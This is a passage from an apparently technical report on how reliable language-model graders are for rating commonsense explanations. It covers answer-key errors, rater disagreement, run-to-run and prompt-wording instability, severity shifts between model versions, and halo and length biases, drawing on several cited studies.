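In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) checked the answer keys of two commonsense benchmarks. They took 125 questions from Social IQa, which covers social situations, and 125 from CommonsenseQA, the source of half of ACORN's explanations. People rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Nobody rated more than one answer to the same question, so the ratings couldn't depend on comparing the options.

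In one item, Ash retakes a failed test and redeems themselves, and the question is how Ash will feel. Five people rated each answer:

| Answer | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Relieved | 5, 2, 5, 5, 4 | 4.2 |
| Accomplished | 4, 2, 5, 2, 5 | 3.6 |
| Proud | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.8 |

"Proud" has the highest average, but the benchmark's key gives one of the other two answers. The same kind of mismatch occurred in 22.4% of the questions from each benchmark. Chance must account for some of these mismatches, since there were only five ratings per answer. But when Palta and colleagues read the mismatched questions, they found a clear fault in nearly all of them, most often ambiguity or an option that didn't fit the question. They also read an equal number of other questions and found no prominent fault in most of them.

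People agreed with the keys more often when they saw all the options together and chose the best one. The majority choice then matched the key on more than 87% of all the questions and on about 70% of the mismatched ones. So which answer people find most plausible depends partly on whether they rate the options separately or compare them, just as an explanation's grade may depend on whether grading is pointwise or pairwise.

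Disagreement matters for graders that receive the keyed answer. Suppose someone answers "proud" and explains that Ash has overcome an earlier failure, but the keyed answer is different. A grader without the key could rate this explanation highly, and most people would probably agree, while a grader with the key might mark it down for supporting the wrong answer. Reference answers improve grading only when they are right, or at least clearly better than the alternatives.

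### Alternatives to the majority label

The explanation rated 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5 shows how much a grader's error depends on the standard. The table gives the error, in stars, for a grader that gives the explanation three, four or five stars.

| Standard | Correct grade | Error of a 3 | Error of a 4 | Error of a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 3.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
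| Distribution | 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5 in equal shares | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Acceptable ratings | 3 or 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Expert panel | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The last two rows depend on more information than the five ratings. For the acceptable ratings, suppose each rater had listed every rating they found reasonable: {2, 3}, {3, 4}, {4}, {3, 4} and {4, 5}. Three people accept a 3, four accept a 4, one accepts a 2 and one accepts a 5, so only 3 and 4 have majority support. For the expert panel, suppose the people who gave 2, 3 and 4 stars are teachers, and the team uses the middle of their three ratings.

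Suppose the majority label for an explanation is four stars and an expert panel gives it three. A grader that gives three stars is one star off by the majority label but exactly right by the panel's grade, and the reverse is true for a grader that gives four. Because the measured error depends on the standard, a published error rate means little unless the authors name the standard they used.

Another standard is that a grader should predict how people's ratings will spread, as well as where they will centre. The error in the table is the average distance between the grade and the five ratings. No single grade gets it below 0.8, because people disagreed. A grader that assigns probabilities can do better. If it gives 0.3 to three stars, 0.5 to four and 0.2 to five, the error falls to 0.3. Here the error is the average number of stars the probability would have to move to match the human ratings.

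This only works if the grader's probabilities reflect how people differ, and the evidence from Nguyen and colleagues is discouraging. They treated each model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of "yes" answers in an imaginary population, then scored the statements with the same method they had used for people's answers. Among 35 models, the highest correlation with the human scores was 0.43, compared with 0.60 between the two halves of the human sample. GPT-4o reached only 0.13. Many models put nearly all their probability on one answer even when people were divided. Nguyen and colleagues suspect this comes from the later stages of training, which reward a single preferred response.

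**Allowing several acceptable ratings.** Asking each rater for only one rating hides why people disagree. Suppose half the raters say "yes" and half say "no" to whether an explanation's facts are true. This split could mean that every rater found both answers reasonable and picked one at random, in which case either grade is fine. It could also mean that half of them would accept only "yes" and the other half only "no", in which case either grade will contradict half the raters.

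Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, proved that asking raters for a single label can't distinguish such cases unless the instructions specify what to do when more than one label fits. They prefer to settle this in the instructions, for instance with a "maybe" label for cases where both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. Where that is impossible, they recommend asking raters for every label they find acceptable. This takes more thought per item, but in their experiments about 100 items rated both ways were enough to correct the ratings of the rest fairly well.

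They also tested how much the choice of standard matters, using 11 rating tasks and nine models. Graders picked for their agreement with single choices performed up to 31% worse than those picked using sets of acceptable labels. In a toxicity task from an earlier version of the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight graders by agreement with single choices and Mistral Small ranked seventh, but Mistral Small was the best when sets of acceptable labels were used.

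These figures come partly from simulation. Guerdan and colleagues had no data on all the labels human raters would accept for these tasks, so they tested different assumptions about how often a person who chose one label would also have accepted the other. They based the range of assumed rates on the behaviour of language models. The 31% is therefore an estimate of how bad the problem can get, and human raters may be more or less flexible than they assumed.

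A team can also name a panel of experts in advance and use their judgment as the standard. This is natural in law or medicine, but it is less obvious who the experts on commonsense explanations are, since almost every adult has the relevant knowledge. Brassard advises starting from the practical purpose and describing the ideal judge for it before trying to align a model with anyone. For a homework tool, that judge might be a teacher, and for a chatbot, a typical user.

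Experts can disagree too. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners grade the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. The examiners' agreement (alpha) was 0.75 on the ten answers to two questions where the official rules settled the grade, but −0.34 on the five answers to the third question. Some of those five answers reached the correct conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, and the rules didn't specify how to grade that. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

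If two examiners give an answer 7 points and the third gives it 1, the average is 5, which none of them would defend. The majority grade of 7 at least reflects a coherent reading of the rules, but it discards the other reading. Of 26 language models that graded the same answers, 22 scored in or near the majority's range, and none consistently scored in the minority's. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that choosing a grader by its agreement with the panel would favour the majority reading in any case. Their evidence for the minority reading is thin because it comes from one examiner and a handful of answers to one question. But the same selection effect would occur wherever a team picks the grader that best matches a majority label.

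### Noise to average out, or information to keep?

The case for averaging is that people get tired, misread a sentence or click the wrong star, and these errors, which are unrelated to an explanation's quality, tend to cancel out over several raters. In COPA-SSE, her earlier collection, Brassard caught some of these errors by having workers rate five explanations and then the first one again. If the two ratings differed by more than one star, she disregarded that worker's ratings. A two-star change within a few minutes is very unlikely to reflect a lasting difference in standards. She allowed a one-star change because seeing the other explanations might reasonably change a person's mind.

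If disagreement were only noise, a language model's grade could serve as an extra vote when human ratings are scarce. Brassard tried this on ACORN, where adding a model to two human raters raised the correlation of their combined vote with the five-person label from about 0.81 to 0.83. Three human raters reached 0.89, though their own votes count towards that label. Adding a model to three human raters slightly lowered the correlation.

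A reason to keep disagreement is that it often has a cause worth knowing. Palta and colleagues found that people agreed less on the best answer when the two most plausible answers had similar ratings, so disagreement helped to identify questions without a clear best answer. A majority label hides this kind of information. Ratings of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 4 produce the same label as 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5, though the first explanation satisfied everyone and one person had a serious objection to the second. Brassard makes the related point that graders that raise alpha by agreeing with the majority help to reproduce majority labels, but lose some of the diversity in human opinion.

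Both accounts can be true of the same item. The person who gave two stars may have misread the explanation or may have noticed that it left out a step. Asking them to rate it again a week later and give a reason would help show which happened. If they misread it, averaging the ratings is safe. If they noticed a missing step, it is better to decide whether the rubric should penalise the omission and then have the explanation rated again under the clearer rule.

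Few teams have the resources to do this for every item, but they can do it for the most divided ones if they have kept the individual ratings. They can also calculate a majority label, an average or a distribution from five ratings later, but can't recover the five ratings from a single grade of 4.

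## Would the grade be the same on another run, with another prompt or from another model?

A grader may give the mosquito explanation five stars on Monday and four on Tuesday, even though the explanation hasn't changed. The model may have picked a different label at random, someone may have reworded the prompt, the team may have switched models, or the provider may have updated the old one. Random changes mostly cancel out over many explanations. But a new prompt or model can raise or lower all the grades together, and a developer may mistake that shift for a change in the explanations.

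### Temperature, and why zero isn't always repeatable

A grader's output varies because the software draws each token at random, using the probabilities that the model assigns. A setting called *temperature*, T, controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens:

p_T(s) = p(s)^(1/T) / Σ p(r)^(1/T)

Here p(s) is the probability of token s at a temperature of 1, and r runs over all possible tokens. If a grader gives the mosquito explanation a probability of 0.6 for five stars, 0.3 for four and 0.1 for three at a temperature of 1, two runs will give the same rating 46% of the time. At 0.5, the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and two runs will match 65% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of five stars approaches 1, so software set to zero picks the most likely token every time.

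Even then, the grade sometimes changes, though in theory it never should. This happens because computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. With three digits of precision, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down to 1,000 at each step. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds up to 1,010.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why the order of additions varies. Servers process several users' requests together, and the number being processed at once affects how the hardware groups its additions. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and all the later text builds on that choice. The company sent the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen3 model 1,000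 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that always adds in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical, but in a separate speed test this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26.

A grader that writes out its reasoning before giving a label has hundreds of chances to diverge in this way, instead of the few it has when it prints only a label. But rounding matters much less than deliberate randomness. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) ran the same grading prompts five times. Agreement between runs (Fleiss's kappa) was 0.89 at a temperature just above zero and 0.39 at 0.7.

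### How often do repeated runs agree?

Published figures for how often a model repeats its own grade differ widely. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight models three times each at a temperature of 0.6. On the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, the most consistent model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

Frohn (2026), in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, got much steadier results with a scoring prompt from Khan Academy, an online education provider. The models scored 900 conversations in which an AI assistant asked high-school students to explain their answers to mathematics questions. Each call covered one yes/no criterion, and the prompt included notes and examples of correct and incomplete responses. Agreement across three to seven calls was between 0.89 and 0.97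 for the four models tested. For yes/no labels, this means that at least 91% were the same across three runs.

Temperature can't explain the gap, because Frohn used a higher one. The task and the scale probably explain much of it. The student conversations averaged 15 to 22 words, and the grader had to decide one specific point. An MT-Bench grader has to form an overall preference between two much longer texts, which may be about equally good, and it has three labels instead of two. Haldar and Hockenmaier's results support this, since all three of their models were steadier on SummaC, where the grader only decides whether a summary is consistent with its source. Alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.33 for Llama 3.1, from 0.51 to 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1, and from 0.56 to 0.79 for Qwen3.

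Models also grade less consistently when the answers are close in quality. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 13 models compared pairs of answers, then compared them again in the reverse order. Inconsistency roughly tripled when all the answers came from one model instead of six models of different strengths. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on nearly a quarter of the harder pairs. These figures combine randomness with any preference for the first or second position. Even so, developers who compare two versions of one model may get similarly inconsistent verdicts.

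Reasoning may also make the label vary between runs. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 can reason at length before giving a label, and random differences in that reasoning can change it. Frohn's repeated calls used no built-in reasoning, or as little as the model allowed.

This suggests that grades on ACORN's "supports" and "contrastive" criteria should be fairly steady across runs, since each concerns a specific point in a short text. The overall star rating is more like an MT-Bench verdict, so its repeatability needs a separate test.

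### Steady but wrong

Frohn's graders repeated their own labels much more consistently than they matched people's. GPT-5.4's self-agreement was 0.94, but its kappa with the majority label of three trained raters was 0.70. A majority vote over seven calls raised no model's kappa by more than 0.02, which makes sense because the calls already agreed on nearly everything.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found a more extreme case in two small models that run on a local computer. The models scored 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same answers.

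| Grader | Same score in all three runs | Correlation with people | Mean bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.28 | +23.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.34 | +9.5 points |

LLaMA was the more consistent of the two, but also the less accurate. On mathematics questions, its scores had a correlation of only 0.03 with people's. The people's scores had an average correlation of 0.97 with each other, so disagreement among them doesn't explain the low figure. The graders were small and old, and the answers they graded came from GPT-2, which is far weaker than today's models, so these results are weak evidence of how accurate a current grader would be.

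A temperature of zero makes grades more repeatable, but it may not make them more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier report that it reduced accuracy on SummaC by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, which is no larger than the usual variation between single runs and could be due to chance. In Frohn's study, GPT-5.4 Nano's agreement with people (kappa) was 0.56 at zero and 0.75 at a temperature of 1, while the larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed. Randomness alone probably doesn't explain Nano's improvement. Its runs at a temperature of 1 agreed with each other at 0.89, and at zero it should usually have picked the labels that most of those runs gave. Something else may have differed between the two sets of calls.

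### Rewording the prompt

Brassard tested six variants of her default prompt on GPT-3.5, all meant to keep the task the same, and counted how many labels changed. One variant added three meaningless criteria, such as whether the explanation was "fizzlewopped".

| Change to the prompt | Share of all labels that changed | Share of overall ratings that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless criteria added | 7.4% | 16.2% |
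| Slight paraphrase | 8.4% | 22.4% |
| Longer wording | 10.3% | 26.4% |
| Instructions repeated with each example | 13.0% | 35.4% |
| Criteria in a different order | 13.7% | 40.6% |
| Instructions after the explanation | 18.3% | 45.8% |
| Average | 11.8% | 31.1% |

The prompt that put the instructions last also repeated them with each example. Repetition alone changed 13.0% of the labels, so the new order probably accounts for only part of the 18.3% that changed with this prompt. The comparison also lacks a second run of the default prompt, which would have shown how many labels change by chance.

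The overall rating was the least stable criterion, followed by new information, where an average of 19.8% of grades changed. Both have more possible labels than the yes/no criteria and so more room to change, but the number of labels seems to matter less than whether a criterion has a clear answer. "Supports" has up to six possible labels, and only 4.2% of its grades changed.

These results are mainly of historical interest because GPT-3.5 is obsolete, and Brassard notes that the exact values may be outdated. Newer graders are still sensitive to wording, though the size of the effect depends on how researchers measure it.

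The most careful test comes from Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, who gave 25 graders 880 items from four tasks. Each grader judged every item four times, twice with one wording and twice with another. The cost of rewording is then

cost = agreement between repeats of one prompt − agreement between the two prompts

If a grader repeats its label on 96% of items with the same prompt and on 90% with a reworded one, rewording lowers agreement by six percentage points. Without subtracting the 4% of labels that change anyway, ordinary randomness would count as sensitivity to wording. The method fails for very erratic graders, because their agreement is already too low for rewording to reduce it much. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results where repeated runs with the same prompt agree on less than 90% of items.

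Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, but by the team's own threshold the loss was large enough to matter in practice on only two. The largest loss, about three times the next largest, was on rating the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. It was still the largest when the team merged the five ratings into two, so the longer scale isn't the only reason. This matches Brassard's finding that overall ratings were the least stable, and suggests that star ratings of explanations are still the grades most likely to change. Within one family of models, larger graders weren't reliably more consistent.

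Subasic and colleagues found a much bigger effect of wording. They gave five graders, including GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5, five wordings of each prompt at a temperature close to zero. Agreement across wordings averaged 0.40, compared with 0.89 when the prompt stayed the same. Agreement across wordings was highest (0.69) for judging whether an answer follows from the evidence provided and lowest (0.26) for judging the general quality of a conversational reply.

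Some of this drop may reflect differences in meaning between the prompts. One prompt asks whether a reply is "understandable", and another asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A clumsy reply can be understandable without being easy to comprehend, so a careful grader could answer "yes" to one prompt and "no" to the other. When Subasic and colleagues asked people whether pairs of prompts required the same task, the average score was 76 out of 100. Bellibatlu and colleagues had to withdraw an earlier version of their benchmark, partly because one of its rewordings had reversed the meaning of the answers.

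People who rated with the different wordings agreed with each other more than the models did, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.80. But Krippendorff's alpha, which is usually close to Fleiss's kappa, was only 0.63 for the same ratings, so the gap between people and models may be smaller than it looks. Subasic and colleagues also conclude that frontier models have the same problem, but for GPT-5.1 they report its agreement with GPT-4o, which doesn't show how much its own labels changed between prompts.

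The majority verdict over repeated runs may still depend on the prompt's wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a test with two prompts and 20 runs of each. The majority verdict changed with the prompt on two of ten questions for GPT-4o-mini and on three of ten for GPT-4.1-mini. The sample is tiny, and the verdicts on some of these questions may have been so evenly split that the majority of 20 runs could change by chance.

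*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a restructured prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own reliability test. This is a sensible rule for anyone grading explanations, because a team that adds a sentence to its rubric halfway through a project can't assume that a score of 4 still means the same thing.

### Switching to another model

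The best evidence on differences between models comes from essay scoring. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had models score 2,377 essays three times each at a temperature of 0.7. Twelve models scored the main set, 977 Portuguese practice essays for the ENEM, a Brazilian national exam. Graders scored each of five skills from 0 to 200, for a total of up to 1,000 points. Eleven of the models also scored the other 1,400 essays, which are in English. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data.

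The table shows the results for the Portuguese essays. A negative difference means that the grader was stricter than the human scores.

| Grader | Average difference from human scores | Change from the previous version | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | – | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | +45 | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | −133 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | – | 0.55 |
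| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | −19 | 0.56 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | – | 0.52 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | – | 0.47 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | +125 | 0.50 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | – | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | – | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | −71 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | – | 0.49 |

(Sunkavalli calculated the changes before rounding, so two of them differ by a point from what the table implies.)

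All the correlations are between 0.47 and 0.56, so a team choosing a grader by correlation would see little difference between the models. But the models differ in average severity by up to 219 points. On average, Llama 3.3 scores essays 30 points above their human scores, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores them 189 points below. This matters most when a score decides an outcome, such as whether an essay passes. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays would pass on their human scores but fail on Nova Lite's.

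The human scores come from websites that correct practice essays, and nobody recorded who gave them, so it is uncertain how strict the models were compared with a good human rater. This doesn't affect the 219-point gap between the models.

For the English essays, Sunkavalli had separate scores from two trained raters. The raters' averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the gap between the highest and lowest averages among the 11 models was 15% to 33%. This comparison exaggerates the contrast because 11 graders usually have a wider range than two, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. By that measure, the models' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters'.

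Untrained people would probably have done worse than those two raters. ACORN's strictest and most lenient raters were 1.06 stars apart, or 27% of the range of its one-to-five scale, while the 219 points are 22% of the ENEM scale. Models may therefore differ in severity about as much as crowdworkers do. But a single model often grades everything, while a crowdworker is usually one of several raters.

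A model's severity can also change with the essays and the wording of the rubric. Llama 3.3 was the only lenient grader on the Portuguese essays, but on the English ones it was stricter than the trained raters by 19% of the scale. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubric, the graders' ranking from strictest to most lenient stayed nearly the same in Portuguese (Kendall's tau 0.89) but changed considerably in English (0.56). Graders can also be strict with some essays and generous with others. Compared with people, every model was harsher on the better essays than on the weaker ones in two of the four English sets. In another set, the pattern was mostly reversed.

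This result comes from essays, which are much longer than explanations of commonsense answers and serve a different purpose. It still matters for explanations because both kinds of grading require a model to place prose on a scale without an answer key. A rubric can describe a four-star explanation, but the grader has to decide how many flaws it may have, and different models can decide differently.

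There is little direct evidence on explanations. Brassard reports that GPT-4o gave the explanations in ACORN 3.03 stars on average, and people gave them 3.07. But GPT-4o marked 33% of the explanations as containing unnecessary information, compared with 17% for people. A grader that seems well calibrated overall can therefore be much too strict on one criterion. No comparable figures exist for a dozen models on the same explanations, so we don't know how much their ratings would differ.

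A model's size can also affect how much its grades change with other settings. In *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment*, Jung, Lu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to grade the clinical reasoning of 21 medical students on a scale from 1 to 5. Human experts gave an average of 3.19. GPT-4o-mini gave 3.52 at a low temperature with an ordinary prompt, and almost 3.9 at a higher temperature with a prompt telling it to act as an expert. GPT-4o stayed at about 3.3 to 3.4 under all conditions. In Sunkavalli's study, by contrast, setting the temperature to zero moved no grader's average by more than nine points out of 1,000. Jung and colleagues' sample is small, but their result is a reason to check the average as well as the correlation after any change of settings.

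### When the provider updates the model

A team's grader can change without the team choosing a new one, because providers release new versions and retire old ones, and some model names can later point to a different version. All five version changes in Sunkavalli's study shifted scores by more than chance would explain. Four were changes within a product line, and the fifth was the move from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4.

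The shifts between versions had no consistent direction. Claude Sonnet became 45 points more lenient with version 4.5 and 133 points stricter with version 4.6. Sonnet 4.6's scores correlated slightly better with human scores than its predecessor's did, but it was the strictest of all 12 graders. Assuming that a newer version will be closer to human scores is therefore risky.

The 133 points are 13% of the ENEM scale, which is equivalent to about half a star on a five-star scale. Suppose a developer grades one model's explanations in spring and a new model's in autumn, after an update has made the grader half a star stricter. The new model would score half a star lower even if its explanations were equally good, and many real improvements would produce a smaller difference than that. Sunkavalli found that calibrating each version of the grader on human-scored essays can largely remove such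 a shift in the average score.

Agreement with people, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, changed measurably in four of the five cases, rising in two and falling in two. This contradicted Sunkavalli's prediction that updates would change severity without affecting agreement, which would make them hard to notice. A team that regularly compares its grader with human ratings would therefore have a fair chance of noticing an update, although a fall in kappa doesn't show whether the grader has become stricter or more lenient.

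The study compared models as one cloud platform served them, so the platform's software could have caused some of the shifts. A user's scores would change either way. Users also can't always keep the old version. During the study, the provider cut off Sunkavalli's access to Claude Sonnet 4, so only 11 models scored the English essays.

### Dividing up the spread

*Variance components* measure how much each source of change adds to the total spread of the scores. In an invented example, two graders each rate the mosquito and sleeping-pill explanations twice.

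| Explanation | Grader A, run 1 | Grader A, run 2 | Grader B, run 1 | Grader B, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquitoes | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Sleeping pills | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The average of all eight ratings is 3.5, and their variance (the average squared distance from 3.5) is 2.00. It has four parts:

- **Explanations: 1.56.** The mosquito explanation averages 4.75 stars and the sleeping-pill explanation 2.25. Each is 1.25 from the overall average, and 1.25² = 1.56.
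- **Graders: 0.25.** Grader A averages 4 and grader B averages 3, so each is 0.5 from the overall average.
- **Graders and explanations combined: 0.06.** Grader B is half a star stricter than A on the mosquitoes but one and a half stars stricter on the sleeping pills. A constant difference in severity can't account for this.
- **Repetition: 0.13.** Grader B's ratings change by a star between runs, while A's stay the same.

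Differences between the explanations therefore account for 78% of the spread, which is the part a team wants to measure. The other 22% comes from the grading. These figures describe only the eight ratings, so researchers use a larger sample to estimate both parts for other graders and explanations, and they correct for chance differences between the averages.

Sunkavalli did this for the Portuguese essays. The last column gives the standard deviation, which shows the typical size of each effect in points.

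| Source of the spread | Share of the variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | 56.7% | 117 |
| Essay topics | 3.5% | 29 |
| Graders | 16.7% | 64 |
| Graders and essays combined | 14.3% | 59 |
| Graders and topics combined | 1.0% | 16 |
| Repetition | 7.8% | 43 |

Variation between repeated runs is the smallest of the three main grading effects, so averaging many runs of one model would help little. If a team picks one of these graders at random and runs it once, the components imply a typical error of about 98 points relative to the average of all such graders. Averaging an unlimited number of runs would only reduce this to 88 points. Much of the variation between runs is also avoidable, since 38% to 100% of it, depending on the grader, came from the temperature of 0.7.

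If one unchanged grader scores two sets of explanations, its average severity affects both equally and cancels out of the comparison. If a different model or version scores the second set, the difference in severity becomes part of the measured difference between the sets, and scoring more explanations won't remove it.

Variance components also leave out any error the graders share, because they measure only how the scores differ from each other. Eleven of Sunkavalli's 12 graders gave lower scores than humans did, and the average for all 12 was 88 points below the human scores.

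## Which features of an explanation distort its grade?

A grader may give the same score on every run and still base it on the wrong feature of the text. The most direct test is to change one feature of an explanation and see which scores change. Correcting only the grammar, for example, should raise the score for writing and leave the other scores the same.

### Changing one thing at a time

Brassard built 540 pairs of explanations on this principle, each aimed at one criterion.

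| Criterion | How the second version differs | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Well-written | GPT-3.5 rewrote a clumsy explanation more fluently | 98 |
| Related | An explanation with similar ratings, but for another question, takes its place | 81 |
| Factual | Its statements are negated | 92 |
| New information | Only the first sentence remains | 94 |
| Unnecessary information | It has extra, loosely connected statements | 81 |
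| Contrastive | It no longer discusses the wrong answers | 94 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 graded both versions. With the verbatim prompt, GPT-4 changed its label for writing in only 33% of the fluency pairs and its label for factual correctness in 61% of the factual pairs. People's labels changed in every pair because Brassard had discarded the pairs where they didn't. This filter explains little of the gap, since she discarded only two of the 100 candidate fluency pairs and eight of the 100 factual ones.

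The 33% may still make the grading look worse than it was, because Brassard chose originals that people had already labelled as badly written, and raters agree so little about writing that another panel would probably have accepted some of them. The 61% is harder to excuse because these edits turned true statements into false ones. Both graders are old, and current models may do much better.

One factual pair is about candle smoke. In the original, blowing on a candle puts out the flame, which causes smoke, and the smoke can get into the eye. In the edited version, blowing can't put out the flame but smoke can, and smoke can't get into the eye. The table shows how people rated the two versions.

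| Criterion | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Well-written | yes | yes |
| Related | yes | yes |
| Factual | yes | no |
| New information (0 to 3) | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Unnecessary information | no | yes |
| Contrastive | no | no |

Factual correctness changed, as it should, but so did new information and unnecessary information. The score for new information fell by more than half, although under ACORN's guidelines, raters should ignore truth when they judge it. Brassard found that people's ratings of new information changed with every kind of edit, and suspects that they were rating how much *useful* information an explanation contained. The label for unnecessary information may have changed because false statements seemed out of place. It may also have changed because GPT-3.5, which smoothed the wording after the edit, added the filler "it is important to note that".

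A grader would therefore change one label here if it followed the rubric strictly, but three if it matched the people. Some side effects are also correct under the rubric. When Brassard cut an explanation about a faulty mailbox down to its first sentence, no general fact remained, so "factual" changed from "yes" to "not applicable".

### Halo

These side effects count as halo only where the text doesn't justify them. When Brassard replaced explanations with unrelated ones, GPT-3.5 changed its labels on every criterion except contrast, even though an explanation's grammar, for example, doesn't depend on the question it appears under. She concludes that GPT-3.5 was oversensitive to relatedness and couldn't rate the other criteria separately.

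This edit is a weak test of the halo effect, however, because it replaces the whole text, and the new text may actually be worse in other ways. One edit replaced a sentence about unpaid bills and debt with "Cleaning is motivated by friend staying overnight." People's ratings also changed on every criterion except contrast, and they had good reason to rate the writing lower.

GPT-4 did better overall, but it changed its label for writing in 49% of the pairs with added statements, compared with 33% of the pairs where the writing itself had changed. Some of these label changes are justified, since "well-written" includes coherence and the added statements could be incoherent. In one pair, an explanation about warming up with a hot drink included the added statement that drinking coffee must come before sipping it. Still, the label changed more often with added statements than with better writing,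 so it partly measures something other than writing quality.

Halo matters most when a developer uses the separate scores to find out what is wrong with a model. Suppose the share of explanations with factual errors rises by 10 percentage points in a new version, and each of those errors also lowers the explanation's score for new information by 1.2, as in the candle example. The average score for new information falls by 0.12, and the developer wrongly concludes that the model has become less informative as well as less accurate.

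People show halo too. In essay scoring, Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that language models show more of it than trained human raters.

### Too strict on some criteria, too lenient on others

A grader's errors on a criterion can also go mostly in the same direction. Brassard compared GPT-4o's average rating on each criterion with the average of people's majority labels. The last column shows the average size of the disagreement, regardless of direction.

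| Criterion | Scale | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o is | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 0 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 | the same | 0.03 |
| Related | 0 to 1 | 0.93 | 0.89 | stricter | 0.05 |
| Well-written | 0 to 1 | 0.72 | 0.65 | stricter | 0.16 |
| Unnecessary information | 0 to 1 | 0.17 | 0.33 | stricter | 0.21 |
| Factual | −1 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.62 | stricter | 0.19 |
| New information | 0 to 3 | 1.11 | 1.31 | more lenient | 0.44 |
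| Overall | 1 to 5 | 3.07 | 3.03 | slightly stricter | 0.53 |

The largest bias concerns unnecessary information, where a higher score is worse. GPT-4o and people disagreed on 21% of the explanations, and GPT-4o flagged 16 percentage points more than people did. This means that about 18.5% of all explanations were flagged only by GPT-4o, and about 2.5% only by people. GPT-4o caught roughly 85% of the cases that people flagged, but more than half of its flags were false alarms. Its low correlation with people on this criterion (0.46) is mostly because it is too strict.

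The bias on factual correctness is harder to interpret because Brassard's averages score "not applicable" (−1) below "no" (0). GPT-4o's average would be 0.12 lower if it had rejected the facts in an extra 12% of the explanations. It would also be 0.12 lower if it had found no general facts in an extra 6%, which would not make it a stricter grader. Distinguishing the two cases requires counting each label separately.

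GPT-4o gave higher scores than people did for new information and also found more unnecessary information. Perhaps it counted more of each explanation, useful or not, as an addition to the question. Its individual overall ratings were off by half a star on average, but most of these errors cancelled out, so its average overall rating was close to people's.

A constant bias cancels out when one grader compares two models, but a preference for a feature such as length helps whichever model writes longer explanations.

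### Length

Two studies from 2026 tested many of the same graders for a preference for length and got very different results. Norman and colleagues used ordinary pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench and correlated the difference in length between the two answers with the grader's verdict. The correlation was below 0.011, or practically zero, for all 21 graders.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used artificial pairs instead. For each of 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote an answer and then a version with more elaboration but no new facts. The longer text in a pair was on average 2.8 times the length of the shorter one. Since the content was supposed to be equal, the right verdict was a tie. Soumik measured the preference for length as

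preference = share of verdicts for the longer answer − share for the shorter answer

which is 1 for a grader that always picks the longer answer and −1 for one that always picks the shorter. Soumik also measured the preference for Markdown, a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold type, over plain prose with the same content. All five of Soumik's graders also appear in the study by Norman and colleagues.

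| Grader | Correlation of length and verdict (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for longer answers (Soumik) | Preference for Markdown (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
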